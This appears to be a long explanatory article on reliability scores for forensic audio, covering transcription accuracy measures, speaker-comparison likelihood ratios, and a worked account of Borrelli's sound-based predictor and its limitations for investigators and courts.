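# Reliability scores as a guide for investigators reviewing forensic audio

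## The recordings, the tools and the people who review them

Forensic audio is recorded sound that bears on a criminal investigation or a trial. It may come from a hidden microphone, a prison telephone, a police officer's body-worn camera or an interview room. Police forces and prisons collect far more of it than their staff can listen to, and some have begun to try software that turns speech into text, compares voices or looks for signs that a voice is machine-generated. The software makes many more mistakes on some recordings than on others. A reliability score is a prediction, usually a number from 0 to 1, of how far a person can trust the software's output for a given recording.

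Investigators and examiners work with these recordings. An investigator looks for leads in a case and may have hundreds of hours of audio to review. An examiner is a specialist who reports on a recording to a court and may spend weeks on a few minutes of it.

### Kinds of forensic audio

Specialists often use the term "forensic audio" more narrowly. In *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, Harrington explains that forensic speech scientists tend to mean poor, indistinct recordings that a listener can hardly follow without a transcript. Typical examples are covert recordings, made with a device that police plant in a car or house or that an undercover officer carries. CCTV with sound, doorbell camera recordings, and videos and voice messages from seized phones are similar. So are emergency calls, because the words that matter often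 come from somebody shouting behind the caller.

Wiretaps can collect a large volume of communications. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 wiretaps that American judges authorised. Those that agencies installed ran for an average of 47 days. The busiest federal wiretap, in a Californian murder investigation, intercepted 298,626 messages in 90 days, or more than 3,300 a day, though messages are not necessarily speech. Most intercepted communications are of no use to the case, or at least were not in the same office's *Wiretap Report 2005*, which put the incriminating share at 22 percent.

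Prisons record far more than their staff listen to. In 1999, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Criminal Calls* found that the US Bureau of Prisons recorded all inmate calls except those prearranged with attorneys, and that staff listened to about 3.5 percent. By the time of the office's 2020 *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Inmate Communications*, Bureau policy required staff to monitor every social communication of high-risk inmates, but staff told the auditors that the volume made this impossible. The audit found thousands of these inmates' communications from 2015 to 2017 that staff had monitored only in part or not at all. Many were emails, so the finding applies to workload in general, not just to audio.

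NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reports millions of hours of American body-worn camera footage, the vast majority of which nobody ever watches, but gives no exact count. PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026), a British policy brief, includes among its police use cases a system that would write a short summary of an officer's video from a public order incident.

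Police interviews are the cleanest of the four types of recording. In England and Wales officers must record every interview with a suspect, normally in a quiet room where everyone knows they are being recorded. Even so, the suspect may mumble, and several people may talk at once, since a solicitor, an interpreter and two officers may also be in the room.

### Why so much of it is hard to hear

Someone who hides a microphone under a car seat has little control over where the speakers sit or whether they turn on the radio. In *Forensic Speech Enhancement*, Fraser, Aubanel and colleagues (2024) list the usual problems as badly placed microphones, poor equipment settings, and loud, intermittent noise such as traffic, television or other people's conversations. People who do not know they are being recorded also interrupt each other, move about, whisper and shout, often in a dialect the listener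 does not share. Fraser and colleagues point out that such speech can be hard to follow even in a good recording.

Engineers express the balance between speech and noise as a signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀ (power of the speech ÷ power of the noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the speech and the noise are equally strong. This is roughly like a conversation in a packed pub, where a listener can follow a simple sentence with effort but easily loses a name or a number. At 15 dB the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise, which is still audible, like a fan running in an office, but hides few words, if any. Below 0 dB the noise is stronger. In *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system*, Harrington (2024) had people transcribe speech at 6, 0 and −3 dB, and their transcripts became significantly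 worse as the noise rose. The transcripts were also substantially worse for unfamiliar accents, which the signal-to-noise ratio does not measure.

The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't account for the type of noise or for echo. A steady engine hum obscures speech less than babble or music at the same level, and echo can blur speech in a room with hardly any noise. The ratio also depends on which sound counts as the signal. If investigators want to hear a suspect shouting in the background of an emergency call, the caller's voice counts as noise, even if it is clear.

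### What the three tools do

A recogniser converts recorded speech into text. Harrington explains that, at a basic level, the program calculates the most probable sequence of words to fit the sounds. Some of its errors are therefore fluent, which makes them hard to spot. In one of her examples, a speaker breaks off mid-word, saying "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", and the recogniser transcribes the broken-off phrase as "a cookie".

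A speaker comparison system measures how well the voices in two recordings match. Typically, one recording is of an unknown voice from the crime and the other is of a known person. For use as evidence, examiners usually want the result as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one proposition divided by its probability under a rival proposition. A ratio of 100 means that the observed similarity is 100 times more probable if the same person spoke on both recordings than if two different people did. The odds that the suspect is the speaker also depend on everything else in the case, so they may not be 100 to 1.

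A synthetic speech detector needs only one recording. It scores how strongly the sound resembles machine-generated speech, and the user sets a threshold above which the recording counts as suspect. Developers train these detectors on examples of real and generated voices, so a new voice generator or a phone line that strips out fine detail can cause errors.

Each of these programs will return an answer for any sound file unless its developer has built in a way to decline. Speech recognisers, for instance, have produced words from the musical instruments in a recording of a band rehearsal. The answer looks much the same on the screen whether the recording was good or hopeless, so an investigator might want a reliability score beside it.

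### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate. Someone who knows what the speaker said writes out a reference transcript, lines it up with the recogniser's text so that the two differ as little as possible, and counts the differences:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

One of the sentences in Harrington's evidence works as an example:

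| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | touch | wood | we'll | be | alright |
| Recogniser | touch | wood | with | we | alright |
| Error | none | none | substitution | substitution | none |

The speaker said five words. The recogniser replaced two of them with other words, missed none and added none, so the word error rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent if a program adds enough words that nobody said.

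Word error rate counts every error the same, which is a serious weakness in police work. Harrington also gives the example of "I did not do it" transcribed as "I did do it". One word of five is missing, so the error rate is 20 percent, half that of the first example, yet the error turns a denial into a confession. An investigator can therefore conclude from a low word error rate that most of the words are right, but not that the important ones are.

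A more basic problem is that calculating a word error rate requires a reference transcript, and Harrington considers it practically impossible to know what the speakers said in a poor recording from a real case. Researchers can measure the rate on test material but can only predict it for the recording an investigator has.

### From triage to court

Richard Rhodes, a forensic practitioner whose experience Harrington draws on, once had to transcribe a recording in which the police believed the speakers were discussing quantities of drugs. Suppose a device in a car made a similar recording that runs for an hour.

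The first stage is triage, which means deciding which recordings to examine first, later or not at all. An investigator who spends an hour on a worthless recording loses that hour. Skipping an important recording is far more serious and harder to detect, because every later check applies only to recordings already selected. A case involving letters shows what reviewers can miss. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recounts that three men imprisoned for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing wrote about 90 letters to Islamic extremists between 2002 and 2004.

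Transcription, the next step, is slow. Detective Sergeant Ben Stephenson of the Metropolitan Police told the House of Lords Public Services Committee, in *Police transcription* (2025), that a typist needs around a day for 30 minutes of interview. Rhodes estimates that an expert needs 60 to 100 times the length of the recording to transcribe indistinct audio, so the hour in the car would take 60 to 100 hours. Harrington thinks it very likely that experts are not involved in the vast majority of cases with relevant speech, and that police officers and typists write most of the transcripts. London detectives have informally tried automatic transcription of interviews. They get drafts much sooner but with more errors, and in some drafts the software had added a third person to the conversation. A mistake in a transcript puts false wording into a document that others will rely on, and primes them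 to hear that wording when they play the recording.

An investigator then has to interpret the words. Someone on a drugs inquiry who reads about "weights" has an obvious interpretation available, and if it is wrong, police may search the wrong house or spend weeks on a false lead. The damage is still fairly easy to undo if somebody goes back to the recording, but that does not always happen. In London the officer responsible for a case often did not conduct the interview, and may be checking its transcript months or years later. The Metropolitan Police does not let officers outside specialist crime use automatic text as the formal interview transcript, but Stephenson said that nothing stops them from using it for the summary that goes to prosecutors for advice on charging. An error by the recogniser could therefore affect a charging decision before any typist has heard the interview.

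An expert may examine the recording if it is very poor, if the parties dispute the words, or if the court wants an independent transcript. Whether the police ask for an expert also depends on money and on whether anyone on the case knows such experts exist. Experts typically start without information about the case, write several drafts and, where possible, involve a second transcriber. In Rhodes's case, this work showed that the speakers had been talking about how much they could lift in the gym. In the one small proficiency test that Harrington cites, experts did better than lay people on poor evidential audio, and groups of experts did better than single ones, but experts can still be wrong. A wrong word in an expert's report is more harmful than the same word in an officer's notes, because a court has more reason to believe it. An expert who wrongly calls a passage unintelligible may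 deprive one side of evidence it needs.

In court, the recording is the evidence and the transcript is, in principle, an aid to hearing it. In practice, lawyers often read interview transcripts aloud instead of playing the recording, and when they do play an indistinct one, the jury may hear it through loudspeakers in an echoing room. Fraser and colleagues say that these transcripts typically come from investigators on the case, and that the law assumes judges and jurors can check them by ear. Reading the transcript undermines that check because it primes listeners to hear the words on the page. The Research Hub for Language in Forensic Evidence, at the University of Melbourne, stresses that different people can hear the same audio very differently, so a word that was clear to the transcriber may not be clear to a juror who hasn't read the transcript. If a transcription error reaches court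 uncorrected, an innocent person can be convicted or a guilty one can go free.

Software that estimates its own trustworthiness could help at several of these stages, but the shortage of listeners is worst at triage. In *Automatic Reliability Estimation for Speech Audio Surveillance Recordings*, Borrelli, Bestagini and colleagues (2019) proposed a method of this kind to find the uncorrupted portions of huge collections so that analysts can focus on them. Suppose the hour recorded in the car gets a score of 0.3. An investigator could leave it until last because the sound is probably bad, or have a person listen to it at once because the automatic transcript is probably wrong and may have missed an important sentence. When nobody can listen to everything, the investigator has to decide which of these to do.

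## What a reliability score measures

The score of 0.3 for the hour in the car is a prediction of how closely a recogniser's transcript would match the words people spoke there. No correct transcript of that hour exists to check the recogniser's against, so developers run the recogniser on recordings whose words they already know, measure how closely each transcript matches, and train a second program to predict the match from the sound. The reliability score for a new recording is the second program's prediction.

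### An exact definition

The definition needs a measure of agreement between the spoken words and the automatic text. Borrelli and colleagues, whose score concerns automatic transcription, use a simple one:

agreement = number of different words in both texts ÷ number of different words in either text

reliability score = the agreement that a program predicts without knowing the spoken words

In the "touch wood" example, the two versions share three of their seven distinct words, so the agreement is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. "I did not do it" and "I did do it" share four of five, which gives 0.8. This measure ignores word order, so a recogniser that turned "Steve paid Mark" into "Mark paid Steve" would get a perfect 1, though swaps like this are rare. Other developers predict the word error rate instead.

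Depending on the program, a score of 0.8 can also mean either a predicted agreement of 0.8 or an 80% probability that the agreement will pass a set mark, such as 0.5. Suppose 100 excerpts each score 0.8 and the predictions are accurate. If the score is a predicted agreement, each transcript should have an agreement of about 0.8. If it is a probability, about 80 transcripts should pass the mark and 20 should fail, and some of the 80 may only just pass. Investigators can't tell from the number alone which kind of score it is, so the developer has to specify.

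The score is also specific to one recogniser. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) studied three audio large language models, programs that take speech as input and reply in text. They trained predictors to sort recordings by how many errors a model would make. For one model, predictors trained on another model's errors were 9.7 and 12.9 percentage points less accurate than a predictor trained on that model's own errors. Correcting for the systematic difference between the models cut the loss to about 2 points and required measurements on only 5 percent of the shared test material. A police force that replaces its recogniser would therefore need to check its predictor again, though perhaps not rebuild it.

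Developers use the term "reliability score" for different tasks. *Evaluating reliability of audio data for use in speech processing* (2026), a US patent, describes a score for whether audio is fit for speech processing in general. A related application, *Evaluating reliability of audio data for use in speaker identification* (2023), describes a score for whether audio is fit for identifying the speaker. Five clear words may be enough for a correct transcript but far too few to compare voices, so a score for one task doesn't apply to the other.

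### Sound quality and intelligibility

Several programs estimate how good a recording sounds to a listener. Javadi and colleagues tested how well such estimates predict transcription errors. They added noise, music and echo to audiobook recordings and sorted the results into four classes by the word error rate of one model, Qwen2-Audio: zero, up to 10 percent, up to 30 percent, and more than 30 percent. Three of the sound-quality programs put only 31, 48 and 56 percent of the recordings in the right class. Even sorting by the exact signal-to-noise ratio, which the researchers knew because they had added the noise themselves, was correct for only 65 percent. The model could transcribe some sentences through far more noise than others, even when the type of noise was the same.

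The paper's own predictor, which uses the model's internal representation of the sound, got 83 percent right, and 80 percent with voices, noises and rooms absent from its training. The recordings were of people reading aloud, with noise added afterwards. They included no whispering, interruptions or muffled speech, so the figures are probably too optimistic for covert recordings.

Intelligibility is closer to what an investigator might expect a reliability score to measure, but it concerns how much a human listener can understand. A program that estimates intelligibility put 62 percent of the same recordings in the right class, which is better than the estimates of sound quality but well below the dedicated predictor. The comparison involved no human listeners. Intelligibility also depends on who is listening. A detective who grew up with a suspect's dialect may follow a conversation that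 a colleague can't, but the recogniser gives them both the same poor transcript.

### The recogniser's own confidence

Many recognisers calculate a confidence score from the probabilities they assigned to the words in their output. A high score means that the recogniser assigned low probabilities to the alternatives, but all the candidates, including the chosen words, may be wrong. *Automatic Speech Recognition Quality Estimation*, a thesis from the University of Trento, notes that commercial recognisers often don't provide this score, and that when they do, it is usually biased towards the recogniser that produced it.

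Confidence is still informative. In the test by Javadi and colleagues, the average probability of the model's chosen text classified 69 percent of recordings correctly, more than any estimate of sound quality or intelligibility. The model did much worse when the researchers prompted it to predict directly whether its transcript of a recording would be free of errors. It often predicted an error-free transcript for recordings in which it then got many words wrong, and giving it one good and one bad example beforehand helped only a little.

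A reliability score from a separate program can be low while the recogniser's confidence is high. An investigator who sees only one of these numbers beside a transcript needs to know which one it is. Either can be badly calibrated, meaning it doesn't match the share of outputs that prove correct.

### Relevance

A transcription score does not take into account whether the speakers are discussing a crime, although Borrelli and colleagues describe the portions their method selects as relevant as well as uncorrupted. An investigator who starts with the high scores will read the most accurate transcripts first, but these may have nothing to do with the case.

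Searching for relevant recordings by keyword depends on accurate transcripts. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (2026) shows that accuracy matters less when the question is about a whole collection. The method combines automatic transcripts of many recordings with human transcripts of a random sample, which are used to correct the machine's average error. Suppose a recogniser finds the word "knife" in 3 percent of 10,000 recordings. In a sample of 200, it finds the word in 7, or 3.5 percent, while human transcribers find it in 10, or 5 percent. The recogniser's rate is 1.5 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the collection is 4.5 percent.

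That figure could help a police force learn how often officers meet people with knives, but it wouldn't help an investigator find the recordings, because the correction changes only the total and not the individual transcripts.

### The strength of evidence

Enzinger and Morrison (2017), in *Empirical test of the performance of an acoustic-phonetic approach*, apply the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of evidence, to an Australian case in which a woman stood trial for lodging fraudulent tax returns through an automated telephone line. For the voice in the calls, the ratio is:

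likelihood ratio = probability of these voice features if the defendant called ÷ probability of these voice features if some other woman called

The prosecution's expert noted that the pitch was similar in the calls and in the defendant's police interview, at a little over 200 Hz, which she said is normal to slightly high for a woman. Enzinger and Morrison conclude that this pitch was about equally probable whether the defendant or someone else had called, so the ratio was close to 1 and the similarity was almost useless as evidence. (Morrison had testified for the defence.) The expert also heard an unusual pronunciation of the vowel in "no", which only a small proportion of Australians use.

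Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose that the defendant uses this pronunciation in 60 percent of her calls, and that 3 percent of calls by other women contain it. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.03, or 20. As *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains, a court should then combine this with whatever it believed before:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

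If the defendant was one of 100 women who could equally well have called, the odds that she made the call were 1 to 99 before the evidence. A ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent, so it does not show that she probably made the call.

The tax line used speech recognition to interpret callers' answers, and one of the calls contained 15 clear instances of "no". The software would have recognised that word from almost anybody. Suppose the recording has a reliability score of 0.95, and the chance of a score that high is 90 percent if the defendant called and also 90 percent if another woman did. The likelihood ratio of the score is then 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the odds at 20 to 99.

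There is a small exception when the recogniser does badly with the defendant's accent and well with most others, because a low score is then slightly more probable if she was the caller. The relevant evidence in that case is her accent, which an examiner can study directly. Clear sound can also help an examiner measure more features of a voice, but this may lower the ratio as easily as raise it, since those features may show that the speaker is probably not the suspect.

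Speaker comparison software often produces a different measure, a similarity score. Two voices can be very similar in ways that thousands of other people share. Statisticians can convert similarity scores into likelihood ratios, but the conversion loses information. *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence* (Garton, Ommen and Carriquiry, 2020) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that the converted ratio can be far too large or too small, and can even favour the wrong side. In the paper's simulations, the converted ratio usually fell in the same broad band as the true one, in 69 to 99 percent of cases depending on the settings.

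Forensic scientists disagree about whether to express the strength of voice evidence as a likelihood ratio. Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, describe three other frameworks that examiners have used, and *The notion of speaker individuality and the reporting of conclusions* argues that the ratios are more equivocal than their supporters claim. A transcription score doesn't measure the strength of voice evidence under any of these frameworks.

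### "Reliability" in forensic science and in law

Forensic scientists often use "reliability" to mean that a method gives similar results when repeated, and "validity" to mean that the results are right. Enzinger and Morrison measured both qualities in two methods of comparing voices, under conditions like those of the tax case. One method used the features that the prosecution's expert relied on, and the other was a standard automatic system.

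| | Overall error (1 = no information, lower is better) | Typical spread of the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and vowel in "no" | 0.83 | up to 2.8 times higher or lower |
| Automatic system | 0.40 | up to 4 times higher or lower |

The method that used pitch and one vowel was more consistent than the other, and in this sense more reliable, but it was nearly useless.

American evidence law uses the word "reliability" differently. In the 1993 *Daubert* case, the US Supreme Court said that "evidentiary reliability" depends on scientific validity. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts, and the expert must have applied reliable methods reliably to the case. In 2003, a federal court used these rules to exclude an expert who had compared voices by listening to them and by looking at spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Australian law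 doesn't require proof that a method works, and the court in the tax case admitted similar testimony because another court had done so 35 years earlier.

In law and science, reliability concerns a method and how someone applied it, whereas a reliability score concerns one recording. A lawyer who finds "reliability: 0.95" in a case file could easily think the software had passed a legal or scientific test. "Predicted transcript accuracy" would be a safer label.

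### Five hard cases

The table compares the notions on five recordings. The reliability score column gives the value a good predictor should produce, and the last column concerns evidence of who is speaking. Consistency and legal fitness have no column, because a single recording can't have either.

| Recording | Sound quality | Intelligibility | Recogniser's confidence | Reliability score | Relevance | Evidence of identity |
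|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech, decisive word wrong | High | High | Probably high | High | High | Needs separate analysis |
| Dialect that defeats the recogniser | High | High for a native speaker | High or low | Low | Unknown | Needs separate analysis |
| Silence with invented text | No speech to judge | None | Can be high | 0 | None, though the text may look relevant | None |
| Clear talk about nothing | High | High | High | High | Low | Needs separate analysis |
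| Strong speaker match from two noisy seconds | Low | Low | High or low | Low | Unknown | Weak or unknown |

Suppose a suspect says 60 words, one of which is "not", and the recogniser misses only that word. The agreement is 59 ÷ 60, or 0.98. A reliability score of 0.98 would predict this agreement almost exactly, but the transcript would still contain a confession that the suspect never made. An investigator therefore has to listen to any sentence that matters, however high the score.

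A clean recording of dialect speech is hard to score for a predictor that has mostly learned about noise. Javadi and colleagues wanted to study damage to the sound, so they sensibly left out of their training data any recordings that the recogniser transcribed badly even before they added noise. As a result, their predictor had no examples of clean speech that the recogniser can't follow, and it might give such a recording a high score.

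A recogniser may produce "bring the money on Friday" from ten seconds of an empty room. The word error rate is then undefined, because its formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. The agreement is 0, because the two texts have no words in common. However, a predictor trained only on speech may give a score above 0, and the invented sentence is the kind an investigator would search for. A separate check for whether anybody is speaking would help more than a better score.

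Suppose two suspects spend an hour discussing football in a quiet kitchen. The sound and the transcript score high on every measure, but an investigator looking for a plan can move on. An examiner might find the same recording useful because it provides plenty of clean speech to compare with an unknown voice. Relevance depends on the question, which is one reason no program can calculate it from the sound alone.

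Suppose a speaker comparison system reports a very high similarity between a suspect and a voice heard for two seconds in a noisy street. Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2026), in *CoLMbo-SV*, point out that a user can't tell from such a score which similarities support the match or how the recording conditions affected it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, say that an examiner should first decide whether there is enough comparable speech, and should test the method on recordings of similar length and quality. Enzinger and Morrison had 76 seconds of the unknown caller's speech, and a test on that much material would reveal little about how the method performs on two seconds. Until somebody does a suitable test, the likelihood ratio is unknown, and it may well be close to 1. Mistakes can be very serious. Cenceschi and Meluzzi (2023), in *Transcription and voice comparison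 of noisy interceptions*, describe a probable misidentification in two noisy recordings, which they examined only after a court had convicted the person.

### What "qualitative" can mean

Developers sometimes describe a reliability score as qualitative feedback, even when it is a number with two decimal places. ISO's international standard *Forensic sciences* distinguishes quantitative from qualitative ways of expressing an expert's opinion. For example, an examiner might write "moderate support" instead of giving a likelihood ratio between 10 and 100. For a reliability score, "qualitative" can mean any of three things.

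Reliability scores may only rank transcripts. If one recording has a score of 0.8 and another 0.4, an investigator can infer that the first transcript is probably better, but not that it is twice as good or good enough to use. Squaring both scores would give 0.64 and 0.16, which keeps the order the same but makes one score four times the other. Investigators can use such a ranking to decide the order in which to review recordings, but not where to stop.

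A coarse category, such as one of the four error classes used by Javadi and colleagues, allows a stronger inference because each class corresponds to a range of word error rates. If a recording is correctly placed in the 10 to 30 percent class, an investigator can expect about one to three wrong words in every ten. Javadi and colleagues' predictor chose the wrong class for 17 percent of recordings, nearly always an adjacent one. Categories also hide some differences and exaggerate others. Transcripts with error rates of 11 and 29 percent fall in the same class, while those with 9 and 11 percent fall in different ones.

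In its weakest sense, a reliability score only flags a recording for a person to check. Javadi and colleagues have a similar use in mind for voice assistants, which could ask the user to repeat a question. Investigators can't ask the speakers to repeat themselves, so they have to go back to the audio, and the flag doesn't indicate what they will hear. They also can't assume that unflagged recordings are fine unless somebody has listened to a sample of those too.

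## Predicting from the sound whether a recording can be transcribed

A program that scores recordings before anyone has listened to them must rely on the sound alone. The 2019 method of Borrelli and colleagues does this. *Data Driven and Signal Processing Techniques for Audio Forensics*, Borrelli's 2022 doctoral thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, contains a full explanation of the method. She describes the score as "qualitative feedback" for investigators, and suggests that someone installing a hidden microphone could also make a few test recordings and move the device if they score badly. The method is now mostly of historical interest because its recogniser is out of date, but it is simple enough to follow step by step, and later predictors have much in common with it.

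### From sound to score

The program needs a label, which is the value it learns to predict. Borrelli used the same agreement as in the "touch wood" example, which she writes as:

η = |T ∩ T̂| ÷ |T ∪ T̂|

T is the set of distinct words the speaker said, T̂ is the set of distinct words in the automatic transcript, and the vertical bars stand for the number of words in a set.

The program then cuts the recording into windows of 128 milliseconds, a length Borrelli chose with the shortest English words in mind, and calculates 27 numbers, called features, for each window. Some of these, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, describe the broad shape of the spectrum on a scale modelled on human hearing. Others measure how loud the sound is, how often its wave crosses zero, how high its frequencies are, and whether it is closer to a pure tone or a hiss.

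A 2.5-second excerpt contains about 20 windows, so each feature, such as loudness, has about 20 values. The program reduces these to their mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum. With 27 features, this gives 108 numbers, however long the excerpt is. These numbers can reveal noise even though the program never separates it from the speech. In a quiet room, loudness falls almost to nothing between words, so its minimum is low and its standard deviation is high. The sound of a running engine fills those gaps, which raises the minimum and lowers the standard deviation.

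Finally, a second program learns to predict the agreement from the 108 numbers. Borrelli built a classifier, which predicts only whether the agreement is at least 0.5, and a regressor, which predicts the agreement itself. For each, she compared a support vector machine, which fits a smooth boundary or curve to the training examples, with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Once trained, the program can score a new recording without running the recogniser.

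### How well it worked

The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of people reading English audiobooks. Borrelli transcribed them with PocketSphinx, a free recogniser light enough for low-power devices, and kept only the clean recordings with an agreement of 1. She then added ten kinds of noise, including traffic, a restaurant, a train and other people talking, at seven levels from 0 to 15 dB. This gave her 70 noisy versions of each recording. Because the clean recordings all had an agreement of 1, any loss of agreement had to come from the noise.

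To test the programs, she trained them on four fifths of the data, tried them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. The results depended heavily on how she scaled the features beforehand:

| Program | Scaling of the features | Classifier: balanced accuracy | Regressor: R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | By standard deviation | 0.875 | 0.83 |
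| Support vector machine | From minimum to maximum | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Random forest | Either | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Borrelli doesn't describe keeping all 70 versions of a recording in the same fifth of the data. If she split them up, a program could train on a sentence with traffic noise and then be tested on the same sentence with restaurant noise, which would make its results look better than they would on new speech.

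Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good recordings and the share of poor recordings that the classifier labels correctly. A value of 0.875 could mean that it labels 90 percent of the good recordings and 85 percent of the poor ones correctly. Suppose an investigator applies such a classifier to 1,000 excerpts from a covert device, only 100 of which are good. It passes 90 of the good excerpts, but also 15 percent of the 900 poor ones, or 135, so only 40 percent of the 225 excerpts that pass are good.

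R² compares the errors of the predictions with the natural spread of the true values:

R² = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the true agreement)

An R² of 0.83 means that the average squared error is 17 percent of the variance in the true agreements, so the typical error is about 0.41 (√0.17) of their standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 0.3, the typical error would be about 0.12. R² also depends on how much the test recordings vary, and these ranged from nearly clean to very noisy. If the true agreements in a real case had half the standard deviation, the same errors would give an R² of about 0.32.

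The regressor also had a systematic error. Its predictions rose with the true agreement but were slightly shifted from it, and they could fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A constant shift doesn't change the ranking of recordings, but it affects a cut-off. If every score were 0.1 too low, an investigator who read only transcripts scored above 0.5 would miss those with a true agreement between 0.5 and 0.6. Borrelli suggests correcting the scores afterwards. To measure the shift, a police force would have to transcribe some of its own recordings by hand.

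An investigator with an hour of audio needs scores for parts of it, so Borrelli also cut the test recordings into excerpts of 10 to 20 windows, or about 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. She classified each excerpt separately and then combined the results for each recording by vote, which was always more accurate. She gives an accuracy of almost 86 percent for excerpts of 2.5 seconds, but it isn't clear whether this figure is for single excerpts or for the vote. If it is for the vote, the classifier would be less accurate than that at finding one clear sentence in a noisy hour.

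The only test on real recordings used audio from a TV studio. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, which is fairly good for a program trained only on audiobooks with added noise. However, Borrelli counted every excerpt with a single speaker as transcribable and every excerpt with several people talking at once as not transcribable, so the test mainly shows that the classifier can often detect overlapping speech. She doesn't give the number of recordings, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

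### What the label misses

Suppose a suspect says "I did not take the money" and the recogniser returns "I did take the money", which turns a denial into a confession. The texts share five of six words, so η is 5/6, or 0.83. Returning "I did not take that money" would be a harmless error, but it would get a lower η of 5/7, or 0.71, because "the" and "that" both count in the denominator.

The label also ignores word order, but Borrelli argues, probably rightly, that a recogniser is very unlikely to find the right words in the wrong order in excerpts of a few seconds.

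Repetition is a more common problem, since a set contains each word only once. The people in the car might say "not" 200 times in an hour. If the recogniser gets only one of these right, η is the same as if it had transcribed all 200 correctly. The label therefore becomes less informative as recordings get longer, and the LibriSpeech recordings lasted about 10 to 90 seconds.

The mark of 0.5 is also more generous than it looks. If a speaker uses n different words and the recogniser replaces k of them with words that nobody said, then:

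η = (n − k) ÷ (n + k)

If the recogniser replaces four of 12 words, η is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5, so a transcript can pass with a third of its words wrong. If the recogniser only leaves words out, a transcript can pass with half of them missing. Such a transcript may be enough for an investigator to tell what people are talking about, but not to rely on any particular sentence.

Word error rate would be a better label in some ways because it accounts for order and repetition, but it still weights every error equally. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) adds six measures of grammar and meaning that can distinguish between errors, such as transcribing the name "Patrick" as "Patricia" and transcribing it as "playing". For an investigator, though, "Patricia" may be the more dangerous mistake, because it is a plausible name and points to somebody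 else. A label for police work would probably have to give extra weight to names, numbers and negations, and someone would have to decide how much.

### A newer recogniser changes the scale

Much more accurate recognisers have since replaced PocketSphinx. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Read What You Hear*, tested four of them on LibriSpeech recordings with added noise. The best had a word error rate of 6.8 percent at 0 dB, the noisiest level in Borrelli's data, and 2.3 percent at 10 dB. If all the errors at 0 dB were replaced words, the formula above would give an agreement of about 0.87. The noises differed from Borrelli's, and an average hides some bad transcripts, but nearly all of Borrelli's noisy recordings would probably pass the 0.5 mark with a recogniser this good.

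A predictor trained on PocketSphinx's errors would therefore reject many recordings that a current recogniser can transcribe. Developers need harder recordings as well as new labels from a current recogniser, because it would fail on so few of the old recordings that the predictor would have hardly any bad examples to learn from.

Many recent studies use Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen, 2025) describes it as still among the best for many tasks in difficult conditions. But on one set of noisy English sentences, Li and colleagues measured a word error rate of 8.9 percent for a large version of Whisper and 2.5 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio language model.

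Field recordings remain hard for current recognisers. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), WhisperX, a version of Whisper, made 157 errors on 484 words of body-worn camera audio, a word error rate of 32 percent. The sample is very small, but the errors had familiar causes such as noise, interruptions and people talking over each other. Cleaning up the sound first made the transcripts worse, although it still helped to work out who was speaking. Borrelli had planned to add a noise filter to her method, but this result suggests that it might not help a modern recogniser.

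### Added noise and real recordings

Adding noise to clean speech is convenient because the developer already knows the words and can make as many examples as needed. But people raise their voices in a noisy room, and adding noise to an audiobook doesn't reproduce that. Borrelli's formula for a recorded signal includes room echo, yet she added only noise to the training recordings. By keeping only recordings that PocketSphinx could transcribe perfectly, she also left out any accents it can't handle, so her predictor has the same gap as the one by Javadi and colleagues.

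Other predictors lose accuracy on real recordings too. *ReFESS-QI* (2025) describes a program that estimates the word error rate after software has separated overlapping voices. Its estimates had a correlation with the true rate of about 0.78 on simulated mixtures of voices and about 0.55 on real ones, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A rival estimator fell from 0.75 to 0.41. Such estimates can still help to sort a large collection, but they are poor guides to any single recording.

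### Predictors that use only the sound

Fish, Hu and Boykin, researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, had a similar idea for backlogs of recordings. *Using Audio Quality to Predict Word Error Rate* considers recognisers that took an hour to process an hour of speech. At that speed, one machine would need about six weeks to process 1,000 hours, so it made sense to start with the most promising files. The researchers' method predicts only the part of the word error rate that comes from the quality of the recording. Errors also depend on what people say, and a recogniser may fail on street names or slang in a clear recording.

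A developer can also use fixed rules, which need no training. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) flags a clip if it contains little speech or long silences, if the speech is faint or barely louder than the background, or if the loudest parts are distorted because they exceeded what the recorder could store. Such rules won't catch a difficult accent, but they give the investigator a reason for each flag.

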